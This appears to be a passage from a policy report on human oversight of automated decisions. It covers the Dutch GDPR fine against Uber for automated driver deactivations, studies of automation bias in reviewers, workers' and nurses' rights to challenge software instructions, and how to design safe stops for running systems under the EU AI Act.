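The Dutch regulator fined Uber for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored how drivers drove and how customers rated them, and temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers flagged for suspected fraud. Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives two examples: drivers who seemed to have taken needless detours to inflate the fare, and drivers who seemed to have accepted trips they didn't intend to complete. Low ratings could also lead to temporary deactivation, and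 the regulator found that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation.

The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained on behalf of the drivers to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. It added to the complaint in 2021. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* puts the number of drivers at 171. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The same complaint had already led the Dutch authority to fine Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for transferring their data to the United States.

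In its decision on deactivations, dated 17 August 2026, the authority fined Uber a much larger sum, €824,990,000, which is the second-largest fine so far under the GDPR. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) calculates that this is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%.

The authority reasoned that a deactivation affects a driver significantly, because a driver with a blocked account can't earn money through Uber. According to the CNIL's summary, there was also a "complete absence of human intervention" in making these decisions, so they were solely automated and fell under the prohibition in Article 22. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at the decisions first. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

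Uber disputes both the facts and the penalty. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and opportunities to contest a suspension. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never made them permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, noting that it had deactivated 126 in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

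That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation. It leaves out the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which probably affected more people, and the authority has not published a total either. Uber's remarks on those suspensions don't answer the main objection, because a person who reviews a suspension three days later hasn't taken part in imposing it. The two sides contradict each other about whether a person was involved in permanent deactivations, so the court will presumably need records of what Uber's staff did.

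Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The law firm Hunton (2026) reports that the authority says Uber has since changed its practices. The fine may well shrink. An analysis cited by PPC Land found that nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far has been annulled in court or is being challenged. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation, which the fine doesn't provide.

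### Scores that settle a decision

Uber could have put an employee between the software and the driver. The EU Court of Justice had already considered how much difference such an employee makes in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

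The court disagreed. According to a paper from the upper house of the Dutch parliament, Eerste Kamer (2025), it ruled that if the outcome of an application depends mainly on an automatically generated probability, producing that probability is automated decision-making under Article 22, even when a human takes the final decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse in almost every case. The judges also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would then owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score worked.

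Suppose a loan officer reads each applicant's score and bank statements, has full authority to approve, and refuses 990 of the 1,000 applicants below the threshold. In California, the officer's involvement would probably take the software outside the privacy rules. In Europe, the 990 refusals suggest that the decisions depend mainly on the score. The officer could reply that the score is good, so a careful person would usually agree with it. The high rate of agreement can't show which explanation is right, so a court would have to ask what happened when the score was wrong.

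A commentary on Mondaq traces the Uber decision to the same reasoning and adds that human intervention must be effective and able to change the outcome. The Dutch authority had already argued in its 2025 consultation on draft guidance that reviewers need real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use that authority when warranted. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) announced the resulting guidelines, which are also meant to prevent unintended exclusion and discrimination.

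The most useful guidance for a benefits office is the advice that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) gave the Dutch government. A public body may use software to select files for investigation without a specific law, provided that it has first examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination and keeps checking. A person must then assess, with meaningful involvement, whether the selection should have consequences. On this view, Ruth's office could let its model choose the 400 files, but Tom would have to examine hers before anyone stopped her money.

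These European rules may loosen. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land reports that the proposal would expressly let an organisation make a decision by software alone, even where a human could have made it.

### Whether reviewers catch wrong outputs

All these rules assume that a competent person with authority will notice when the software is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption by counting how often people followed faulty recommendations.

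*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined how 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The recommendations came from either an ordinary system that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. Choices made with the fair system showed less gender bias, although participants' own prejudices still affected them. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

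The professionals aren't entirely to blame, because discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, and someone who examines one application at a time may be unable to see it. Nadia can find a wrong date by checking Ruth's payslips, but she can't tell from a single file that the model flags café workers twice as often as office workers.

Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters, and the candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI didn't require choosing a weaker candidate. That makes the result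 less relevant to a case like Ruth's, where the software's recommendation contradicts the evidence.

Radiologists do face that conflict. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. In the main set, 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
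|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners, which supports the competence requirements in California's test and the directive. But they still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions, even though they could read a mammogram without help and were free to disagree.

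People may defer to algorithms no more than they defer to human experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants received the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. They found no sign that people followed the algorithm more, including among 1,345 civil servants. The civil servants took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud, so they may have been unusually wary of algorithms. If the finding holds more widely, Nadia wouldn't be any more independent if a senior colleague's memo replaced the software.

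*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that child welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow a model's score when it was wrong. The model scores calls to the hotline, and staff decide which ones to investigate. For a time, a technical fault fed wrong data into the model, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low. The researchers later worked out what those scores should have been and found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong ones. This held even where overriding a score required a supervisor's approval.

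"Wrong" here means that the model would have given a different score with the right data, not that the child turned out to be safe or in danger. The study also covered only one county and had no random assignment. But it looked at real decisions by people who knew the work, which counts for a lot when comparing it with experiments that use imaginary applicants. The hotline staff also had information that most experimental participants lack. They knew what the caller had alleged, which the model didn't use, and could look up the family's records. An error in the score could therefore conflict with something they had heard or read. This is probably the best explanation for the difference, and it suggests that Nadia's chance of catching the café's mistake depends heavily on whether she sees the payslips.

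### Ben Green's objection

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, draws a harsher conclusion from research like this. After examining 41 policies that prescribe human oversight, Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies expect of them. Some of the policies forbid decisions by software alone, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green doubts that explanations or a formal power to override would solve the problem.

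Green thinks the policies are harmful as well as useless, because an agency can use a model it knows to be flawed and answer critics by pointing to the official who checks the results. When a mistake comes to light, the official takes the blame, while the managers who bought the model and the company that sold it avoid it. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

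Green fears that people will make a bad model seem respectable, which is nearly the opposite of Huq's fear that they will worsen the results of a good one. Taft, Stettinius & Hollister raise a concern closer to Huq's when they ask whether human decision-makers will always do better than machines as the tools improve.

The Allegheny study is one reply to Green, since it shows that trained staff sometimes catch errors under real conditions. Another is that most of the research concerns reviewers who work through a stream of outputs with no indication of which are wrong. An appeal reviewer starts with a person who says the decision is wrong and usually explains why. Nadia doesn't have to find the one bad payroll entry among thousands, because Ruth has sent her the October payslips. We therefore can't assume that evidence about routine oversight applies to appeals, but there is much less direct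 research on appeals.

Green's alternative also takes effect earlier, before an agency adopts a system. Public approval might have kept a carelessly built fraud model out of the benefits office but, like Huq's audits, it would not correct a wrong date in one claimant's record. The proposal is also meant for government agencies, and Uber has no voters who could refuse to approve its deactivation software.

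The criticism applies strongly to California's definition of human involvement. Having a qualifying reviewer there removes the duties to give notice, explain and offer an opt-out, so a reviewer who qualifies only on paper leaves people worse off than having no reviewer. Legislators could avoid this by keeping those duties whenever software materially influences a decision, as Colorado's act broadly does.

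### Designing a review that can disagree

Green's demand for evidence can also guide an office that wants to improve its reviews. The easiest thing to change is the order of work. Nadia could read the payslips, write down what she thinks happened, and only then open the score. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this approach in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists examining X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, and they took no longer. They were less likely to agree both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so the change makes reviewers more independent but not necessarily more accurate. That may be acceptable in an appeal, because the software has already influenced the original decision.

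The reviewer should also have had no part in the first decision. Under US federal rules for employer health plans, the person who decides an appeal cannot be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate, and must not defer to the original decision. When a decision is automated, the original decision-maker is harder to identify. If Tom merely posted the letter, the people with most to defend are the managers who chose the model and set the threshold. An appeals unit that reports to them isn't independent, even if nobody in it has seen Ruth's file before.

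Managers can undermine a reviewer's authority to override an algorithm by setting performance targets that discourage it. In 2023, Ross and Herman of the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, had told employees to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth said the tool was a guide and didn't decide coverage. If the report is right, the employees had the authority to depart from the prediction but good reason not to. A regulator who asked only whether staff could override the algorithm would have missed this problem, so it makes sense to ask for performance targets and bonus rules as well.

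Many offices ask for written reasons only when a reviewer disagrees with the software. Agreeing is therefore quicker, especially where disagreeing also requires a supervisor's approval. Asking for reasons in both cases removes the imbalance. The reasons should mention something outside the score, such as "the October payslips match the employer's bank transfer", since a reviewer can paste "I have considered all the evidence" into any file. If Ruth had to take her case to court, Nadia's notes would also help her there.

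None of these measures shows the office whether its reviewers catch mistakes. How often they change decisions can be a misleading measure of this. Suppose two reviewers each examine 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions changed | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Right decisions changed | 38 of 950 | 63 of 950 |
| Share of all decisions changed | 6.8% | 6.8% |
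| Wrong decisions afterwards | 58 | 108 |

Both change 68 decisions, but B finds few of the errors and introduces many more. (A, who is as accurate as the reviewer in the earlier example about Huq, still leaves slightly more errors than the software made.) More generally, if *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *d* the chance that the reviewer changes a wrong one and *f* the chance that the reviewer changes a right one, review reduces errors only if:

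**e × d > (1 − e) × f**

If 5% of decisions are wrong and the reviewer corrects 60% of those, review reduces the total number of errors only if the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly changes (*f*) stays below about 3.2%. The share of decisions that are wrong (*e*) is usually much higher among appealed decisions, so *f* can be higher there and review will still reduce errors. If half the appealed decisions are wrong, review helps whenever the reviewer is more likely to change a wrong decision than a right one.

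To estimate *d* and *f*, the office can plant cases with known answers. Airports do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. A benefits office could copy closed files, introduce errors into some by moving a month's wages, leave others correct, and mix them into the reviewers' queue. It must keep the copies away from the payment system, or a test could stop a real person's benefits. If reviewers catch 60% of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. With 200 planted errors, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%.

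Planted cases may also keep reviewers alert. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in simulated luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, but 30% when one bag in a hundred did. The effect is unproven for people reading benefit files, but someone who has seen 300 correct scores in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

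Overturn rates are still worth publishing, particularly separately for each group of reviewers. Suppose the office's own staff change 9% of appealed decisions and an outside panel changes 31%. If the office assigned the appeals at random, the gap isn't due to the type of case, and somebody has to explain it. The panel may be careless with public money, or the staff may be protecting the model. Giving both groups the same planted files would help show which is happening, and would make it harder for a manager to pressure the panel into lowering its rate to 9%.

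## Refusing an automated instruction at work

Ruth's money has stopped by the time Nadia opens her file. Tom could have objected in March, when he noticed that 40 of his 400 stop letters were going to people from the same café chain. But he doesn't know whether he may refuse, whom he should tell, or whether his supervisor will simply give the letters to someone else. American railways have had to answer these questions in writing since 2008.

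### Good-faith challenges on American railways

On 6 January 2005, a freight train in Graniteville, South Carolina, hit a parked train because another crew had left a track switch in the wrong position. A tank car broke open, and chlorine gas killed the engineer and eight other people. The other crew had broken their company's operating rules but no federal requirement. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Operating Rules* (2008) made such rules federally enforceable and gave employees a way to challenge orders that would break them.

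The agency believed that some managers occasionally let employees break the rules to save time. It gave the example of a manager who orders an employee to "shove blind" (push railcars along a track without anyone checking that it is clear) so that a train can leave the yard sooner. The employee may be afraid to object, or may have obeyed so many similar orders that this one no longer seems dangerous.

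The procedure is in section 218.97 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2016). Suppose a yardmaster orders Owen, a conductor, to push rail cars without anyone watching the track ahead. Owen has both the right and the duty to tell the railway if he believes in good faith that the order breaks a rule. Once he objects, the yardmaster cannot require him to make the move until someone has resolved the challenge, but may give him unrelated work in the meantime.

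The yardmaster may also ask Priya, another conductor, to make the move. But Priya must first hear that a colleague has challenged it and, according to the Federal Railroad Administration, get a summary of the reasons. If she reaches the same conclusion in good faith, she can refuse too. A yardmaster who is sure that Owen is wrong can therefore still get the work done, but only by someone who knows about the challenge.

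Most challenges should be settled in conversation, with one side giving way or both agreeing on another method. The agency expected this to take minutes. If the yardmaster thinks Owen is acting in bad faith, or that there is no reasonable alternative to the order, a second officer must review the dispute immediately. The reviewer cannot be the yardmaster or one of the yardmaster's subordinates.

If the second officer decides that the move breaks no rule and orders Owen to make it, the officer must tell him that federal law may protect him from retaliation if he still refuses lawfully and in good faith. That protection comes from a separate statute. Giving this warning also reminds the officer to be confident about the order before issuing it.

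Before his shift ends, Owen may record a protest and keep a copy. This matters even if he obeys, because the agency can fine individuals only for wilful violations, and federal law does not treat a violation as wilful if the employee was following a direct order under protest. He may also ask in writing for a later check on whether the railway applied the rule properly. A designated officer must answer in writing within 30 days after the end of the month in which Owen made the challenge. The railway must keep the answer for at least a year so that inspectors can see which disputes managers and employees failed to settle.

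The procedure covers only orders that would break rules on handling equipment, switches and derails (devices that force runaway cars off the track). Railways whose employees work fewer than 400,000 hours a year in total (roughly 200 full-time jobs) don't have to provide the immediate review, because they may have no second officer available. Their employees can still challenge an order, but the manager who gave it may decide whether it was right.

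Owen's challenge holds up one move, whereas stop-work authority would let him halt the whole site. Urban rail has a rule somewhere between the two. *Good faith safety challenge* (2026), in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets people working on or near transit tracks refuse any assignment they believe is unsafe, even if it breaks no rule. The whole work group must then stay clear of the track until someone resolves the challenge. Under this rule, a manager couldn't send Priya in Owen's place, presumably because a train that endangers one worker would endanger the rest of the group.

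Nobody seems to know how often railway workers use these rights. FAMES's *Roadway Worker Good Faith Challenge* (2024), a safety alert from a committee of unions, railways and regulators, reports that track workers and the person in charge settle the vast majority of challenges at the job site, but it gives no figures. The lack of figures is partly due to the procedure, which produces no written decision when a short conversation settles the dispute.

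### The right to refuse dangerous work

Outside the railways, a worker usually has to point to a danger rather than a broken rule to justify refusing an instruction. In 1974, two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire screen above the floor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks earlier. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift, and the company gave them written reprimands. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld the federal regulation that protects such refusals, 29 CFR 1977.12. The Federal Railroad Administration later cited the case to defend its authority to create the railway challenge.

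The regulation sets a high threshold. A reasonable person in the worker's position would have to conclude that there was a real danger of death or serious injury and too little time to call in an inspector. The worker must also, where possible, have asked the employer to fix the problem. Because nobody rules on this at the time, the worker has to guess what a court will later consider reasonable, and an employer may discipline someone who guesses wrong.

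The railways apply a good-faith standard, which protects a person who sincerely believed there was a problem, even if they were wrong. The agency wrote that an employee who simply misreads a rule has not acted in bad faith, and that it would have serious concerns about a railway that punished the mistake.

Convention 155 of the International Labour Organization, a 1981 treaty on workplace safety, protects workers who leave a situation they have reasonable justification to believe is an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. It leaves the details to national law. The Canada Labour Code, which covers industries such as banking and air transport, sets out a full procedure. The employer investigates first, then the workplace safety committee. If the disagreement continues, it goes to a government official. As on the railways, the employer must tell a replacement about the refusal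 and the reasons for it.

| Rule | What the worker must believe | Who settles a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| US railway challenge | In good faith, that the order breaks a covered rule | A second railway officer, within minutes |
| 29 CFR 1977.12 | Reasonably, that there is a real danger of death or serious injury and no time for an inspection | A court, afterwards |
| ILO Convention 155 | With reasonable justification, that there is an imminent and serious danger to life or health | Left to national law |
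| Canada Labour Code | With reasonable cause, that the work is a danger to them or another employee | Employer, safety committee, then a government official |

When the Canadian government proposed narrowing the legal definition of danger in 2013, it argued that more than 80% of refusals over the previous ten years had turned out to involve no danger, even after appeals. This figure does not establish widespread misuse, because officials see mainly the refusals that employers dispute. If a worker refuses to use a saw with no guard and the employer fits one, the case ends without reaching an official. A finding of "no danger" also means only that the hazard fell short of the legal threshold, so the worker may still have been right that something was wrong.

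These general rights protect workers only from danger to themselves or, in Canada, to other employees, which is a major limit when the instruction comes from an automated system. Ruth may lose her flat because of Tom's letters, but posting them endangers nobody in the office. A nurse whose software recommends the wrong treatment is usually in no danger either.

### Nurses and clinical software

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a nurse's refusal. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when the hospital's AI system flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The protocol called for intravenous fluids, and the charge nurse told Hart to start them. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys were not keeping up and the fluid could end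 up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

Hart got a second opinion within minutes, much as Owen would, but only because a doctor happened to be within earshot. Nurses at UC Davis Medical Center in California needed a doctor's approval to question the results of a widely used sepsis model, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* (2024). A 2021 study found that the model's predictions were substantially worse than its developer, Epic, had reported. Epic says that later studies showed better outcomes for patients and that it has since released an improved version.

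National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, surveyed more than 2,300 members in early 2024. Half said their employer used software to calculate how ill patients were and how many hours of nursing they would need. Of those nurses, 69% said the results didn't match their own assessments. Among nurses whose hospitals used software to score a patient's risk of complications or readiness for discharge, 40% said they could not change a score to reflect their judgement. Among those whose hospitals used software to assess pain or wounds from images and sound, 29% said the same.

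The union was campaigning for a pause on AI in health care, and members with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower. A nurse who can't edit a score doesn't necessarily have to act on it. The staffing figure is more worrying, because a nurse who disagrees with the calculation still has to work without the colleagues the software didn't schedule.

Texas has a procedure that suits this problem. If an employer asks a nurse to do something she believes in good faith would violate her duty to a patient, she can request "safe harbor" in writing before she does it. A peer review committee then decides whether the employer's request was proper, normally within 14 days. Meanwhile, she can usually do the work without risking her licence, and the employer may not punish her for asking. She may refuse outright in narrower circumstances, such as when she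 lacks the basic skills for the task and would expose patients to an unjustifiable risk.

Under safe harbor, the work usually goes ahead and the review follows, which is the reverse of the railway's order. This makes sense on a short-staffed ward, where a nurse who refuses a sixth patient may leave that patient with no one to care for them. But it would have done little to help Hart's patient, who would have received the fluids long before a committee met.

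In 2026, California considered AB 2575, a bill by Assemblymember Liz Ortega that would have given health workers a direct right to override clinical software. Ortega told Capitol Weekly, in *AB 2575 rage against the machine*, that health workers take the blame if they follow a wrong output and risk retaliation if they override it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the bill would have barred employers from punishing a worker solely for overriding the software or solely for relying on it, and let workers who suffered retaliation complain to the Labor Commissioner. It would also have prevented a company whose software harmed a patient from arguing in its defense that a nurse should have overridden it. This would have partly addressed Green's worry that human overseers end up taking the blame for bad software.

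Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September but urged legislators to return to the subject, Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports. He signed a milder bill, AB 1979. From January 2027, it requires hospitals and clinics to take "reasonable steps" to preserve licensed staff's ability to exercise independent judgement when software informs care, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). Professional licensing boards have a role in enforcing the law. The phrase "reasonable steps" leaves each hospital to work out how a nurse can object at night and who responds.

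Other legislators have taken similar steps. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act*, a bill introduced in October 2025, would protect health professionals' independent judgement when they override AI outputs. A 2025 Texas law lets practitioners use AI in diagnosis if they tell patients, stay within the scope of their licence and meet other conditions listed in the American Medical Association's *Issue brief state legislative update AI health care*. The Texas law regulates how practitioners use the software, not what happens when an employer insists on it.

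Unions can also bargain over software before employers introduce it. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative at UC Davis Health, used a right in the union's contract to request a formal discussion about BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs. Beebe told Scientific American that managers had few clear answers about how quickly nurses should respond to its alerts. The hospital dropped the sensor after a pilot of about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. TechEquity's *Take the Mic* (2025) describes contracts in other industries that let workers contest algorithmic decisions, and one that requires an Ohio transit authority to get the union's consent before introducing autonomous vehicles. But only 5.9% of American private-sector workers belonged to a union in 2024, and discussing software in advance doesn't settle what a nurse may do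 when an alert is wrong.

### When software gives the order

Suppose Leila works on a heart ward where software allocates the beds. At 2.10 a.m. it instructs her to take Mr Okafor off his heart monitor and move him to a general ward within 20 minutes, because a patient in the emergency department needs the monitor. His recorded readings have been normal all day, but he fainted at 1.40, and Leila, who has six patients, hasn't had time to enter this in his record.

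Under the railway procedure she would start by talking to the person who gave the order, but no person gave this one, so the hospital has to give her another way to object. This could be a button with space for a one-sentence reason, such as "Fainted at 1.40, not yet charted." The button must pause the transfer and its countdown. If it only records her disagreement, the software may still mark the bed as free and send the next patient up. Tom has the same problem, because if the payment system stops the money on the score alone, forty people will lose their payments even if he holds back the letters, and they won't find out why.

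If Leila doesn't act, the software may also pass the task to the next available nurse, who would see a stable patient and a late transfer and would probably move him. To match what Priya hears in the rail yard, the hospital must attach Leila's sentence to the task wherever it goes, or block reassignment until a reviewer has answered.

Under the railway rule, the reviewer cannot be the person who gave the order or one of that person's subordinates. The closest equivalent to that person in the hospital is the manager who set the 20-minute target and has to meet it. A senior doctor or nurse outside that manager's team could review the transfer, as long as the hospital names one on the rota every night. Running the software again would not count as a review, because it would use the same record, which doesn't mention the fainting.

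The reviewer also has less guidance than a railway officer, who can look up whether an order breaks a written rule. The same problem came up in the drafting of California's AB 2575. One version would have let a worker override the software whenever the worker judged it appropriate for the patient. The amended text in the California Legislature's *CA AB2575* allowed this only where necessary to meet the standard of care or comply with the law. The narrower test is easier to check afterwards but harder to apply at 2 a.m. A hospital could use both tests, letting Leila hold the transfer for ten minutes on the basis of sincere concern and having the reviewer apply the narrower test before cancelling it.

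If the reviewer decides that the transfer should go ahead, they should order it in their own name and give reasons. Leila then has somebody to send her protest to, and the hospital can't later describe the transfer as something the software did. The follow-up check has to reach people who can change the software. They may find that the software treats a missing entry as a normal one, and so could have given the same instruction on three other wards that night. The hospital would need a step for finding those other wards, which the railway rule lacks because a yardmaster's bad order usually affects one crew.

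### Abuse, delay and risk to other people

Railway managers objected that employees would abuse the challenge procedure and that trains would run late. The Federal Railroad Administration replied that track workers already had a similar right and that it had heard no accounts of abuse. It said it would consider amending or abolishing the procedure if employees regularly misused it. An absence of complaints is weak evidence, but employees also have little to gain from a false challenge, because Owen doesn't get the afternoon off and the yardmaster can have Priya make the move.

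The agency described one form bad faith might take, a disguised slowdown in which several experienced employees in one yard each raise a challenge and none can explain what is wrong. With software, a sudden run of similar challenges could also come from a faulty update that gives fifty people the same bad instruction on the same morning. Managers should therefore look at whether workers can state a problem, not at how many object. The agency also noted that an employee who keeps raising mistaken challenges may need training. Many nurses probably need it too, since *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* reports that 60% of surveyed nurses exposed to AI at work said their employer hadn't trained them adequately.

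Harm to other people is a more serious objection than abuse. A railcar can usually stand still for ten minutes without hurting anyone, but a patient with sepsis needs treatment quickly, and the patient in the emergency department needs a monitor while Leila argues about hers. The Canada Labour Code doesn't allow a refusal that directly endangers another person. A hospital can't copy that rule exactly, because following the instruction may itself endanger the patient, as Hart believed. The hospital can require a nurse who refuses a treatment to stay with the patient and call a doctor at once. It can also plan for holds, for instance by keeping a portable monitor in the emergency department.

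Nurses will sometimes be wrong, too. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, estimated in Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false positives. A nurse who ignored all of them would be right about half the time but would miss every real emergency the team had spotted. Hospital policy there requires staff to evaluate each alert, which takes them away from other patients but gets somebody to the bedside. A right to override is safest when nurses use it after that evaluation and can name something missing from the software's data, such as a catheter or a fainting spell.

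Refusal can also push work onto colleagues. If Leila turns down a seventh patient, another nurse on the ward gets him, and telling that nurse about Leila's objection doesn't make the workload safer. Accepting the patient under written protest, as Texas allows, at least keeps the risk from moving to someone else. It also gives the hospital a dated record of each night the software scheduled too few nurses.

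## Stopping a system while it runs

Even if Tom holds back his letters, the office's system will still stop payments to the forty café workers on his list. Somebody has to halt the run to protect them. The office should have decided in advance who may halt it, what state the system should end up in, how quickly it should get there and who may restart it.

The answers affect each other. If any caseworker may halt the run but only the head of department may restart it, a halt on Friday afternoon could leave a whole region without benefits until Monday. A stop that works within a second is little help if it leaves thousands of half-updated records that take the office a week to sort out.

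### Stop categories for machines

Factory engineers have dealt with these questions for decades. The international standard ISO 13850 sets out what a machine's emergency stop must do. IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories, and the American standard NFPA 79 uses the same three. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* describes these categories.

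| Category | What the stop does | Condition of the machine afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the moving parts at once | Parts coast or fall until friction or a mechanical brake stops them |
| 1 | Uses power to bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts the power | Still, without power |
| 2 | Uses power to bring the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on | Still, but able to move |

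Cutting the power at once is often the right way to stop a machine, and it relies on few working parts. But some machines are more dangerous without power. If a heavy grinding wheel takes 90 seconds to coast to a stop but its motor can brake it in five, a worker whose sleeve is caught in the wheel needs the motor to stay powered. A crane that lifts scrap steel with an electromagnet drops its load when the current fails, so the operator should lower the load before cutting the power. According to the equipment manufacturer Schneider Electric, the choice of stop category depends on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do.

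Category 2 stops leave the power on, which suits an ordinary pause, such as when a machine waits for the next box. *Stop Categories*, an article on machine safety, warns that these stops expose people to the hazards of live power. ISO 13850, IEC 60204-1 and NFPA 79 therefore limit emergency stops to Categories 0 and 1, although a Canadian standard also allows Category 2.

Under ISO 13850, when a worker releases the emergency stop button, the machine must stay still until someone gives a separate command to start. Otherwise, releasing the button could set a blade moving while a colleague was still freeing a hand.

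### Stopping software halfway through a task

Stopping software partway through a task can cause errors. Suppose a benefits system sends each payment to the bank and then records it in the claimant's file. If an engineer kills the program between the two steps, the money has gone but the file doesn't show it, so the program pays the claimant again when it restarts. If the system records the payment first, a halt between the steps leaves a file showing a payment that never reached the bank.

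Databases handle part of this problem with transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. If the program stops halfway through a transaction, the database undoes the changes already made. But it can't reverse a bank transfer or retrieve a letter from the post. The office could give each payment a unique number and have the bank reject any number it has already processed. The program could then restart without paying anyone twice.

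The machine categories apply fairly well to software. Killing the program corresponds to Category 0. In a Category 1 stop, the program would take no new claims, finish or undo the current one, and then close. A pause that leaves the program loaded and connected to the bank resembles Category 2 and has the same weakness, since another fault or a mistaken click could restart it.

A controlled stop works well only if the program works in small batches. Finishing the current batch risks one more error if the program sends payments one at a time, but could mean thousands more if it sends them in files of 5,000. The office also has to prepare its fallback, the file of last month's payments, before anyone needs to stop the program.

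### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (the company that supplies it) to enable the people assigned to oversee it to intervene or interrupt it. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must be able to do so through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The article lists this separately from the power to disregard or reverse an output. Nadia needs the power to reverse an output to help Ruth, but somebody has to interrupt the system to protect the next thousand claimants.

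Article 14 doesn't define a safe state, which is reasonable for a law that covers both exam marking and water supply. Exam-marking software can stop issuing marks, but when the software that controls a town's pumps is stopped, the pumps may have to keep running under manual control.

The article lets whoever is assigned to oversight stop the system. If the office assigns only Tom's supervisor, neither Tom nor Ruth has the right to stop it. The article sets no time limit and no rule on restarting. The requirement applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the provider may build measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. A written instruction to telephone a technician might therefore be enough for a system whose errors do harm slowly.

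Article 14 has been postponed along with the Act's other duties for high-risk systems. For high-risk systems embedded in products, it applies even later, from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade association.

### Stop-work authority on offshore rigs

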